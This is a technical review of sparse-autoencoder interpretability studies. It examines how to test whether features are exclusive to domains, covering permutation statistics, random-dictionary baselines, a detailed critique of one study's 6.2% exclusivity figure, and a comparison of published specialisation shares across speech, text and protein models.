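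Pooling many messages makes the sets of features larger. A feature that fires in 1% of messages has a 60% chance of appearing at least once among 90 messages, the smallest sample in the study, and is virtually certain to appear among 1,800, the largest. The eight lowest overlaps all involve AIME 2024, a set of mathematics competition problems with 90 messages, which is consistent with small samples lowering overlap. But AIME 2025 also had 90 messages, and its overlaps with the other seven tasks were no lower than those tasks' overlaps with one another, so sample size cannot fully explain the low overlaps.

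Wu and Zhu found 48 to 50 live features in dictionaries of every width from 64 to 4,096. They suggest that the messages may vary in only a few dimensions or repeat across token positions, or that the SAE training collapsed. They also call for comparisons with size-matched random sets and for measures that account for firing frequency.

### Small p-values and thousands of features

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if the baseline were true. To estimate it with shuffles, an analyst counts how many of N shuffles are at least as extreme as the real data. If there are b of them, the p-value is:

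p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

The added ones count the real arrangement as one of the possible shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one shuffle, 0.05 for 19 and 0.001 for 999. Phipson and Smyth (2010) warn in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that analysts often leave out the added ones and understate p-values by about 1/N. The error is usually small, but it becomes serious when there are many tests, because a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) recommends the formula for practical work, though it notes that some statisticians object because the real arrangement comes from the same distribution as the shuffles only if the baseline is true.

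Testing features one by one requires a correction, because among 10,000 features with no relation to domain, about 500 could pass a test at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005 here. Shuffling would need at least 199,999 rounds to reach that level, but the exact chance formula needs no shuffling. In Luthra's design, a feature that fired ten times in one domain and never elsewhere would reach the corrected level, but a feature that fired only nine times would not.

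Shuffling can also correct directly for the number of features tested. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for features that distinguish a language model's answers to introspective questions from its answers to practical ones, such as a request for a soup recipe. They randomly divided the answers into two groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in mean activation that any feature showed between the groups. If a feature's difference under the true grouping exceeds nearly all of these maxima, it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with thousands of features tested. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, and it needs no further correction.

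The same method could work for strict exclusivity if, in each shuffle, the analyst recorded the largest number of firings among the features that came out exclusive. The share of exclusive features in a whole dictionary is a single number, so it needs only one test. The analyst should still shuffle whole inputs, because features that fire together pass or fail together. Formulas that treat those features as independent make the share look more precise than it is.

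### Random dictionaries that score nearly as well as trained ones

The most thorough comparison with random directions comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
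- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions also start at random but can turn slightly. Their cosine similarity to the starting point, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, must stay at or above 0.8. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions along which the SAE measures activations are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

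The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. One SAE's reconstructions captured 80% of the variation in the activations (its explained variance) after 5% of training, close to the final 86%, while most of its directions had barely moved.

In 2,304 dimensions, a turn of 37 degrees can reach almost none of the possible directions. The researchers calculate that an arbitrary true feature has a chance below 10^−315 of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions. If the soft-frozen SAE does well on a test, it has done so without finding such features.

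They used three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates examples of a concept from other examples and measures how accurately it classifies them. Causal editing swaps feature values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" and tests whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

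The headline results put the random baselines at 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three. These are the averages over three training runs for one SAE type on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
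|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse on editing, and the editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on reconstruction. "Match" therefore overstates the overall result, but the gaps are small enough that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found real features.

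The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three to domain-exclusivity, because exclusivity concerns when a feature fires. The other two have trained encoders, so their features can learn to fire on French even if the directions they write are random. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, although the directions that trigger them were random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size explains much of the probing result, because among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. By the same reasoning, some should line up with domains by chance.

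A separate experiment used artificial data, for which the true features are known. The researchers built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, the top-k type, recovered 43%. All four found almost only the most frequent features. If real SAEs behave similarly, the rare features that make up most of the exclusive ones are also the least trustworthy in the dictionary. However, the artificial features fired independently of one another, unlike real ones, and the top-k SAE's advantage did not appear in the tests on language models.

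### Responses to the random-dictionary results

The gap on one-feature probing (0.69 versus 0.72) may be too small to measure reliably. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the same evaluation five times on an unchanged SAE and found that single-run differences below 0.035 are unreliable. The failure to separate trained from random dictionaries may therefore be partly due to noise in the test. On five-feature probing, the trained SAE led by 0.052, above the threshold of 0.012, although scores also varied considerably between training runs.

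Other tests separate them more clearly. Noël measured how much switching off a feature changed the model's predictions, relative to the size of the intervention. Features in a trained dictionary had 2.10 times the effect of those in an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of those in a soft-frozen one. In the most closely matched comparisons, the second ratio was 1.11 or 1.36, depending on how tightly the directions were held, and 1.11 was statistically compatible with no advantage. Noël concludes that most of the benefit comes from training the encoder.

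*Shared Coordinate System* supports that conclusion by testing how well equivalent terms across languages and databases can be matched by which features fire. On biomedical terms, the trained SAE beat the random encoder by 0.10 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the correct match always ranks first. The random encoder did worse than the network's raw activations on every task.

A dictionary can still be close to random after short training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares dictionaries trained from different random starts. When training compute was limited, their directions agreed almost no better than those of random dictionaries (within 1.5%), even when reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

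None of these studies counted domain-exclusive features, and nobody appears to have published a count comparing trained and frozen dictionaries. The closest evidence comes from the one-feature probing test, whose tasks include identifying human languages and programming languages. It measures how well the single best feature separates a class, so it doesn't measure how many features are confined to one. The missing comparison would take fairly little compute, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. An analyst could run the trained and frozen-encoder versions on the same labelled texts, then compare features with similar firing counts.

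## What lies behind the reported 6.2% against a 5.0% random baseline?

Luthra did not compare the result with a frozen or random dictionary. The 5.0% baseline came from sorting the same prompts into random groups. The exclusive share was a minor result of a study with a different purpose.

Luthra argues that AI systems for perception should consist of specialised parts, as the cortex does, instead of one large network trained end to end. The proposed design has separate encoders for sight, sound and language, a shared workspace that combines their outputs, a controller that chooses which parts to use, and feedback from higher levels to lower ones. The experiment tests one small part of this proposal: whether dividing a dictionary by subject makes its features more orderly.

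### One dictionary against four

The prompts fall into four classes of 50 (vision, language, cross-modal and reasoning), and each class mixes concrete descriptions, abstract explanations, procedures and unusual cases. Luthra ran the prompts through Mistral-7B and recorded the residual stream after layer 15 at each prompt's final token, so the whole dataset is 200 activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

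Luthra mainly compared a single SAE with 1,024 features, trained on all 200 vectors, with four SAEs with 256 features, each trained on the 50 vectors from one class. Luthra used the true labels to choose which small SAE handled each prompt. As a control for size, Luthra also trained one 256-feature SAE on all the prompts. Training took 20 passes over each SAE's data in batches of eight, or 500 updates for the large SAE and about 140 for each of the four small ones.

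Luthra measured exclusivity as the share of "top features" in the 1,024-feature SAE that fire in only one class, and found 6.2%. The same calculation on ten random groupings of the prompts gave the baseline of 5.0% ± 1.0%. Although the study was mainly about divided dictionaries, this SAE is undivided, so the result is relevant to whether features belong to domains.

The other results were:

| Dictionary | Overlap within a class | Entropy | Reconstruction error |
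|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, 1,024 features | 0.557 | 3.23 | 0.0026 |
| The same SAE, shuffled labels (100 runs) | – | 3.52 ± 0.01 | – |
| Four SAEs, 256 features each | 0.711 | not reported | 0.0031 |
| One SAE, 256 features | not measured | 2.70 | 0.0033 |

Overlap within a class is the average Jaccard overlap between the features active on two prompts from that class. Luthra also trained the SAE five times and found an average overlap of 0.364 ± 0.014 between the top features of different runs.

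### Is the gap larger than noise?

The 6.2% is 1.2 percentage points above the baseline, and Luthra does not say what the "± 1.0%" stands for. If it is the standard deviation of the ten random groupings, the true grouping is 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. About 12% of random groupings would then do at least as well, assuming their results are normally distributed. If it is the standard error of the mean, the standard deviation is about 3.2 points (1.0 × √10), and the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations.

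By Phipson and Smyth's formula, ten groupings cannot produce a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if none of them reaches 6.2%. Luthra gives no p-value for exclusivity, and the reported "p < 0.01" is for the entropy result. More groupings would probably not have made the finding significant, because they would only have estimated that 12% more precisely, so a clear answer needs more data.

The gap could represent one feature or several, depending on the number of top features, which Luthra does not state. One feature in 16, five in 80 and 64 in 1,024 are all 6.25%, which many programs print as 6.2%. The difference from the baseline would be one feature with 80 top features (five instead of four) and about 13 with all 1,024.

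The baseline is also oddly high for "top" features. In a sample of this size, a feature that fires on four or more prompts has at most a 1.4% chance of appearing exclusive to one domain by chance. For the average to reach 5.0%, at least about 4% of the counted features must have fired on three prompts or fewer. The true share is probably much higher, because 4% is enough only if nearly all of those features fired just once. Ranking features by how often they fire would exclude them, but ranking by strongest activation might include them, and the measure would then depend heavily on features that hardly ever fire.

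Luthra may instead have listed the top features for each class and counted those that appeared on only one list. The stated definition, top features that "activate uniquely within a single domain", seems closer to the strict test. But the list method would easily explain the baseline, since lists for random groups would differ slightly. It would also change what the 6.2% means, because a feature can be on only one list and still fire in all four classes.

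The choice of classes makes strictly exclusive features hard to find. Cross-modal prompts presumably combine vision with language, so a feature for visual description should fire on both "vision" and "cross-modal" prompts and fail the exclusivity test. Every class also contains the same kinds of prompts, so a feature for step-by-step instructions would fail too. Because the "vision" prompts are text, the result cannot show whether a network that processes images has separate features for images and text.

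### A dictionary trained on 200 vectors

Dictionaries usually have more features than the activation space has dimensions, but Luthra's has 1,024 features for 4,096 dimensions. It is still very wide relative to its training data, with five features for every activation vector it was trained on.

A network trained on so few examples can memorise them instead of learning anything general. In Anthropic's *Superposition Memorization and Double Descent*, toy models that overfitted small datasets stored individual data points, rather than features, in superposition. If an SAE did this completely, with one feature for each prompt, every live feature would fire once and 100% of them would count as exclusive under the strict test.

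Luthra's dictionary is nowhere near that extreme. About 25 features fire on each prompt, so an overlap of 0.557 between two prompts means they share about 18. Most of the features that fire on a prompt therefore also fire on many other prompts in its class. Some features could still fire on only one or two prompts, and these are the most likely to pass the test by accident.

Luthra tested the SAEs on the same prompts used to train them. Luthra calls this standard practice in interpretability research but acknowledges that the features may not carry over to new prompts. Some recent studies hold data back. *Beyond Token Scale* trained dictionaries for activation vectors of the same length as Luthra's, using one billion tokens over 31,250 updates, and set aside about 25,000 pairs of text passages for validation and as many again for testing. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally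 Linear* (2024) describes SAEs for Mistral-7B itself, with 65,536 features and also trained on more than one billion tokens.

The reconstruction errors do not show whether 200 vectors were enough, because a raw error means little without knowing how much the activations vary. Korznikov and colleagues use explained variance, which corrects for this:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

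Here x̄ is the average activation vector. Luthra does not report the variance of the activations. An error of 0.0026 would mean that the SAE explained 90% of the variance if it were 0.026 per coordinate, but only half if it were 0.0052. Luthra describes reconstruction as preserved after the division into four, although the error rose by 19%.

Luthra used 200 tokens, so even good reconstruction would leave the features in doubt. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with versions trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations with only a modest loss. But in one SAE type for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features in the 500-million-token version, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

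The overlap of 0.364 between training runs is hard to interpret for a different reason. Feature 17 in one run has no connection with feature 17 in another, so an analyst has to match features by their directions or firing patterns before comparing runs. Luthra describes no such step. If the comparison used feature numbers, chance could account for the whole result. Two random sets of 547 features out of 1,024 overlap by 0.364 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.014, and both values match the reported ones. The match may be a coincidence, since the real number of top features is unknown. Until someone rules out a comparison by feature number, the 0.364 is poor evidence that the same features reappear. Features often fail to reappear even in much larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only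 30% of features shared between runs of a 131,000-feature SAE.

### Evidence for bias in the entropy result

The entropy result is statistically much stronger than the exclusive share. An entropy of 3.23 is too high for four classes, so it must describe how a class's activity is spread over something more numerous, most likely the features. Luthra writes that lower values mean that features "concentrate in fewer dimensions per domain", which fits that reading.

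An entropy of H nats is equivalent to e^H equally active features. In nats, 3.23 corresponds to about 25 features and the shuffled value of 3.52 to about 34. If Luthra used bits, the numbers are about 9 and 11. Either way, prompts from one class activate a narrower range of features than a random mixture of prompts does.

This difference is very unlikely to be an accident of the labels, since the true value is 29 standard deviations below the shuffled mean. The smallest p-value possible with 100 shuffles is 1/101, just under 0.01, so the reported "p < 0.01" is about as strong as the test allows. The features are therefore biased towards classes, at least on these prompts. The bias may come partly from vocabulary or phrasing shared by prompts in the same class.

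Dictionary size cannot explain the difference between 3.23 and 3.52, because both values come from the same 1,024-feature SAE. Luthra nevertheless treats the 256-feature control (entropy 2.70) as a partial explanation of the result, because it shows that a smaller dictionary lowers entropy without any division by class. That would matter in a comparison between large and small dictionaries. The control would be more informative with its own shuffled baseline, which Luthra does not report.

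For the same reason, the entropy result isn't evidence about the effects of splitting the dictionary. The main text lists it among three effects of "modular decomposition", but Luthra did not calculate entropy for the four small SAEs.

### The missing control for stability

Luthra's main finding is that overlap within a class rose from 0.557 to 0.711 when each class had its own SAE. The gain averaged 15.4 percentage points, with 15.0 for vision, 3.8 for language, 17.4 for cross-modal prompts and 25.4 for reasoning.

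A smaller dictionary might produce such a rise even if the division by class contributed nothing. An SAE with 256 features instead of 1,024 may have to use broader features, which fire on more prompts. The 256-feature SAE trained on all the prompts could have tested this explanation. Luthra claims in the main text, and again in the appendix's section on limitations, that the gain occurs "even at matched capacity". But according to a note under the results table, Luthra did not measure overlap within classes for this control, so the reported data do not support the claim.

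That control would still have differed from the small SAEs in one way, since it learned from 200 prompts and each of them learned from 50. A closer comparison would train four 256-feature SAEs on random groups of 50 prompts, then measure overlap only between prompts of the same class. An overlap near 0.71 would mean the gain came from small dictionaries and small training sets, while an overlap near 0.56 would make the division by class the likely cause.

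Testing on new prompts matters here as well, because a small SAE trained on 50 prompts may represent those prompts consistently but others in the same class much less consistently.

### Biased, exclusive or shared?

Luthra concludes that the features are biased towards domains but not exclusive to them, and compares this to the cortex, where regions respond more to some things than to others without responding to only one. The entropy result supports the claim that the features are biased. If Luthra applied the strict test, about 94% of the top features would have failed it, so most of the counted features would indeed not be exclusive to a domain.

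Those 94% could include both a feature that fires equally often in all four classes and one that fires on 49 vision prompts and one reasoning prompt. Failing to show that features are exclusive to one class therefore does not show that they are shared, which would require similar firing rates in several classes. Comparing overlap within and between classes would also help. If two prompts from different classes overlapped by about 0.55, as two from the same class do, the common core of features would be much the same in every class. Luthra does not report overlap between classes, although it could easily be computed from the same activations.

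The exclusive share is also too imprecise to rule out a modest amount of real exclusivity. If the standard deviation is 1.0 point, the result is compatible with a true excess over chance of anywhere from zero to three points. That range accounts only for the random grouping of these 200 prompts, and another set of prompts or another training run could move the figure further.

The comparison with the brain adds little to this evidence. A cortical region contains very many cells, while a feature is a single dictionary entry, so a group of features would be a closer match for a region. A dictionary with no specialisation would also have an exclusive share close to the random baseline, so the 6.2% is consistent with either a cortex-like arrangement or none.

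The result is also not evidence for or against Luthra's proposed architecture. Luthra would build specialised parts into a system, and this does not depend on an ordinary language model already having them.

Luthra calls the study exploratory and acknowledges many of its limits, including the small sample, the modest effects and the lack of a check that people can interpret the features. The four small SAEs also had an advantage because inputs were sent to them using the true labels, while a practical system would have to learn where to send each input and would make mistakes. Luthra calls for larger studies with held-out prompts, learned routing and dictionaries of matched size.

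### A replication with enough power

The website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists Luthra's paper, but nobody appears to have published a replication, a reply or a revised version. *Mistral-7B-Residual-Stream-SAEs*, which JoshEngels published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides trained SAEs for layers 8, 16 and 24. Layer 16 is next to the one that Luthra studied, so an analyst could measure exclusivity there without training a dictionary, using newly written prompts that were not in the SAE's training data.

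Luthra suggests 200 to 500 prompts per class, but 1,000 would be better, since that gives the 3,000 outside prompts needed to rule out a firing rate above 0.1%. The larger sample would also catch rarer features. A feature that fires on 1% of the prompts in its own class, and on no others, has a 78% chance of firing on at least eight of that class's 1,000 prompts.

Counting only features that fire at least eight times would nearly eliminate accidental exclusivity. If a feature fires exactly eight times, the chance that all eight firings land in one class by accident is about 0.006%, so a dictionary of 65,536 features would produce at most about four false positives on average. If 0.1% of the dictionary were really exclusive and fired at least eight times, the count would include about 66 such features. The analyst should still shuffle the class labels, keeping prompts from the same template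 together.

The result would be easier to interpret if the cross-modal class were dropped or analysed separately, and if every other class had equal numbers of descriptions, explanations and procedures. The analyst should also record every token instead of only the last.

The remaining controls require new dictionaries. The most useful would be an SAE with a frozen random encoder and several trained SAEs with different random initializations. These would take a moderate amount of computing time. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that saving Mistral-7B's activations on one billion tokens took about 60 hours on a single V100 GPU, and training the SAEs took another 36. Every control could use the same saved activations, so only the training would need repeating.

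## How many features specialise by subject, task or type of sound?

Luthra's dictionary was trained on only 200 activation vectors, too few to show how often features are specific to one domain. Researchers have trained much larger dictionaries on models of sound, text and proteins, and report that anywhere from under 0.01% to 28% of features are specialised. Most of these figures are for features that are biased towards a domain or useful in it, and few are compared with a random baseline.

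### Speech, music and other sounds

Aparin and colleagues report the largest shares of specialised features. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 features for each of the 12 layers in two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of labelled multilingual speech, and HuBERT learned by filling in masked stretches of English speech. In Whisper, music features made up roughly 20–28% of those detected at the level of whole recordings, peaking around layer 5. Speech features peaked near 13% in the middle layers. At the level of single frames, which last a fiftieth of a second, speech features made up only about 2% at layer 6 and 3.5% at layer 7.

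All these figures depend on the firing-rate margin. Aparin and colleagues applied it to all three domains at once and then to each pair, and pooled the resulting labels. A feature can therefore have two labels, but the reported shares count only features with one.

This pooling can count one feature as specialised while excluding another that is more concentrated in a single domain. Suppose a feature fires in 60% of music recordings, 50% of environmental sounds and 25% of speech. Only the comparison of music with speech passes the lower threshold for recordings, 0.3, so it counts as a music feature although it fires almost as often on environmental sounds. Suppose another feature fires in 90% of music, 50% of environmental sounds and 10% of speech. It is more concentrated in music, but the comparison of environmental sounds with speech also passes the threshold, so the feature is labelled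 as both music and environmental sound and is not counted.

The rule also helps to explain why environmental sounds seem to have almost no features of their own. In most layers of both models, nearly every feature with a "sounds" label also had a "music" label. A feature gets both labels only if it fires more often on music than on speech, and more often on sounds than on speech, by at least the threshold each time. These features therefore distinguish speech from the other two domains, and many of them would have counted as specialised if music and sounds had been a single domain. The training data may also have contributed to the lack of sounds-only features, since about 45% of the activations came from music, 40% from speech and only 15% from other sounds.

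Counting by recording gives much higher shares than counting by frame because one firing anywhere in a recording is enough, as with documents and tokens. For example, if a feature fired at random on 0.5% of music frames and 0.05% of speech frames, the gap would be 0.0045, far below the lowest frame threshold of 0.04. But the feature would fire at least once in 92% of ten-second music recordings and 22% of ten-second speech recordings, and that gap of 0.70 clears even the stricter recording threshold of 0.5. Real firings come in clusters, so the contrast between frames and recordings would usually be smaller.

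The frame threshold is also hard to reach in a dictionary this sparse. With about 50 of 6,144 features active on each frame, the average feature fires on 0.8% of frames. At most 1,250 features, or 20% of the dictionary, could fire on 4% of frames in any one domain, even if all the activity there were spread evenly among them.

After layer 6, the share of Whisper's features classed as speech features falls sharply when measured on recordings, to a few percent at layer 7, but rises when measured on frames. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the later layer represents speech more locally. A change in how often features fire could produce the same pattern. A feature that fires on 10% of speech frames and 2% of other frames passes the frame test, but it fails the recording test because it fires at least once in almost every ten-second recording of any kind. The fall at layer 7 therefore doesn't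 show that Whisper has lost its speech features.

HuBERT has more speech features than Whisper when they are counted by recording, but fewer when they are counted by frame. Some are easy to interpret, such as one in layer 11 that marks the beginning of speech and another that marks the end. Both are among the five features whose firing rates differ most between speech and the other two domains.

Aparin and colleagues did not compare these shares with a random baseline. Shuffled labels would probably have produced few specialised features, because with 500 recordings per domain, a gap of 0.3 between two firing rates is more than nine standard errors. A dictionary of random directions would be a harder test, because music and speech differ acoustically and probably produce different activations in the models.

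### Spatial and in-context tasks

A smaller share of features appears to specialise in spatial reasoning, though the evidence is weaker. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on three kinds of multiple-choice problem: where one object is relative to another, which way someone faces after a series of turns, and where a point is after a series of moves. In SAEs with 114,688 features for Qwen2.5-7B, 3–5% of features were spatially selective and 12–18% overlapped between kinds of problem.

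An and colleagues ranked features by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the model's output, which estimates how much the feature contributes to the answer. They give no cut-off for "selective" and no baseline for the 3–5% share. The SAEs were trained on just 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, fewer than four per feature, all from the spatial problems themselves, so a dictionary trained on general text would probably give a different figure.

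An and colleagues call the overlap limited and conclude that the three kinds of problem rely on largely distinct features, but the overlap they found is much larger than chance would produce. Two random sets, each holding 3–5% of a shared dictionary, would have a Jaccard overlap of 1.5–2.6%. This comparison may not apply, because the researchers appear to have trained a separate SAE for each kind of problem. Like Luthra, they describe no step for matching features between dictionaries.

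They also report that removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on the turning problems and 14.5% on the series of moves, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. The first result is hard to interpret because Qwen answered only 28% of the English turning problems correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A relative fall of 29% would take accuracy to about 20%, below chance, and a fall of 29 percentage points is impossible. A linear probe, which predicts a variable directly from the activations, also found almost no trace of the direction faced. The "orientation" features may just respond to words such as "north".

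Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, offer better-controlled evidence about tasks. They used three SAEs of 65,536 features each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B: one with an L1 penalty (ReLU), one top-k, and one of the Matryoshka type, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. The model had to solve four tasks from examples or rules in the prompt:

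- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence
- giving the label that the prompt attached to a set of trigger words
- applying rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating single words after seeing a few translations

Each task had 50,000 examples, divided among 1,000 sets of demonstrations or rules, and Hoang and colleagues kept only the examples the model answered correctly. They selected a feature if it was active at the last token in at least 90% of all examples and if, in at least 90% of the sets, it was active in at least 90% of the set's examples. This excluded features that respond to particular words and left between 4 and 78 features per task, or 0.006–0.12% of a dictionary.

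They then deleted each task's features together. As a control, they deleted equally many other features with similar firing rates and strengths, and repeated this 20 times. The model started from 100% accuracy because it had answered every retained example correctly. For the top-k SAE, the results were:

| Task | Features selected | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without control features |
|---|---|---|---|
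| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Deleting the selected features hurt performance more than deleting the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in the ReLU SAE deleting the copying features lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the controls. The features therefore matter for their tasks. Testing whether they matter only for those tasks would require deleting one task's features and testing the model on the others.

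The overlaps suggest that many of the features are shared. In the top-k SAE, copying (five features) and trigger words (nine) had a Jaccard overlap of 0.40, which means that four of the five copying features were also trigger-word features. The highest overlap in the ReLU SAE was 0.13, between trigger words (25 features) and invented categories (78). Jaccard overlap understates the sharing here because the second set is so much larger. The two sets shared 12 features, almost half of those for trigger words.

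Even features selected for only one task may not be specific to it. The criterion requires a feature to be active throughout a task but doesn't limit its activity elsewhere, so a feature active in 95% of copying prompts and 85% of translation prompts would appear only in the copying set. A feature that fires on nearly all text could also qualify.

Hoang and colleagues also compared these features with those that control a factual attribute, the country a city belongs to. The factual sets were much larger (12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the top-k and 3,654 in the Matryoshka), but none shared a feature with the in-context sets from the same SAE. In the ReLU SAE, this lack of overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The factual set covers 20% of the dictionary, so a random set of at least 78 features would have none in common with it less than once in ten million draws. In the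 other two SAEs, random sets would have no overlap with the factual set between 10% and 40% of the time.

The selection methods may account for part of the separation. One selects features that stay active whatever the prompt's content, and the other selects features that change the answer when the researchers swap one city's values for another's. Hoang and colleagues caution that the result covers only the selected features and does not show that the whole dictionary divides this way.

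Wu and Zhu used a looser rule that counted a feature as present in a task if it fired at least once. Under this rule, the tasks appeared to share nearly all their features, and the ten most active features appeared in all nine tasks.

### Subjects, from medicine to proteins

A feature can also be specialised in that it is useful for one subject. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Gemma-2-2B that distinguish machine-written text from human writing. They added up each feature's activation over a text, then tested how well a threshold on that total separated the two kinds of text within each subject.

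Kuznetsov and colleagues found two features at layer 16 that worked across many subjects. In steering experiments, they increased each feature's activation while the model wrote, and linked one to overly complex sentences and the other to complicated presentation of knowledge. Other features worked best in one subject: convoluted syntax in scientific papers, excessive detail in finance, an improper tone in medicine and invented facts in Wikipedia articles. They do not report what share of the dictionary falls into either group, and they ran no baseline for the division.

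The feature that works best as a detector on medical text may also fire on other text. A feature for improper tone could fire as often on Reddit posts as on medical text but separate the classes poorly on Reddit, because people also write in that tone there. The best feature's advantage may also be due to chance, since there are thousands to choose from. One feature that seemed specific to wikiHow actually responded to texts with missing formulas, which were the result of an error in preparing the dataset.

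Labels can also make general features look specialised. The public database Neuronpedia linked the two general features to mathematical expressions and to keywords about diabetes, so an analyst relying on those labels would have counted both as specialised.

Like the Arabic feature, one code feature is less specific to its subject when it fires weakly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes this feature, which is in the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In the top 70% of its activation range, it fires inside Python docstrings, the explanatory notes in a program. At lower activations, it fires in a wider range of text outside code.

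One of the few estimates with a useful baseline comes from research on proteins. *RumiFold* (2026) presents a language model that predicts how proteins fold and describes their functions. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on 104 million residues, the units of a protein chain, and compared the features with annotations of 100,000 proteins. In the version trained on protein functions, 13.7% of live features matched an annotation well enough to be labelled, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detected a protein family or a recurring structural unit, and fired on a few residues in each member.

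The untrained dictionary shows roughly what share of features would match one of the more than 9,000 annotations by chance. The share is about 12 times higher in the trained dictionary, so training clearly increased the matches. A feature that matches an annotation isn't necessarily exclusive to it, since it can detect one family reliably and occasionally fire on others.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports individual features in the DNA model HyenaDNA that each respond to a single nucleotide, one of the letters of the genetic code. These features had high precision, meaning that they seldom fired on the wrong letter. Some missed many occurrences of the right letter, however, so a feature can be specific to its domain while covering little of it.

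In another DNA model, Evo 2, researchers had identified a feature for prophages, which are viral sequences embedded in bacterial genomes. When *LAMBDA* tested the feature on a new set of genomes, it activated cleanly on prophages in some, but in others its activations were noisy or occurred outside them.

### The reported fractions side by side

These are the published shares, with Luthra's for comparison:

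| Study | Model and dictionary | Domains | Criterion | Share | Baseline for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luthra | Mistral-7B, 1,024 features | Four classes of prompt | Top features active in one class only | 6.2% | 5.0%, random groups |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper, 6,144 per layer | Speech, music, other sounds | Margin in firing rate, by recording | Music 20–28%, speech up to 13% | None |
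| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper, 6,144 per layer | Speech, music, other sounds | Margin in firing rate, by frame | Speech 2–3.5% (layers 6–7) | None |
| An and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 114,688 | Spatial problems | Contribution to the answer, no stated cut-off | 3–5% | None |
| Hoang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 | Four in-context tasks | Active in at least 90% of a task's examples | 0.006–0.12% per task | None |
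| *RumiFold* | RumiFold, 16,384 | Protein annotations | Match with an annotation | 13.7% of live features | 1.1%, untrained dictionary |

Only Luthra's definition resembles strict exclusivity. The two Whisper rows come from the same model and dictionaries, but in the middle layers the share of speech features is several times higher when measured by recording than by frame. This difference is as large as many of the differences between studies, so the table cannot show whether networks specialise more by sound than by task.

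### Depth and the breadth of the domain

Comparisons within a single study are safer, and several suggest that features specialise most around the middle layers. Whisper's music and speech features are most common there when counted by recording. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* compared the most active features for texts from the same domain in Gemma-2-2B. The overlap between these features was low in early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end, where features depended more on the particular text. For proteins, the review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which family-specific features were most prominent in early to middle layers and declined later.

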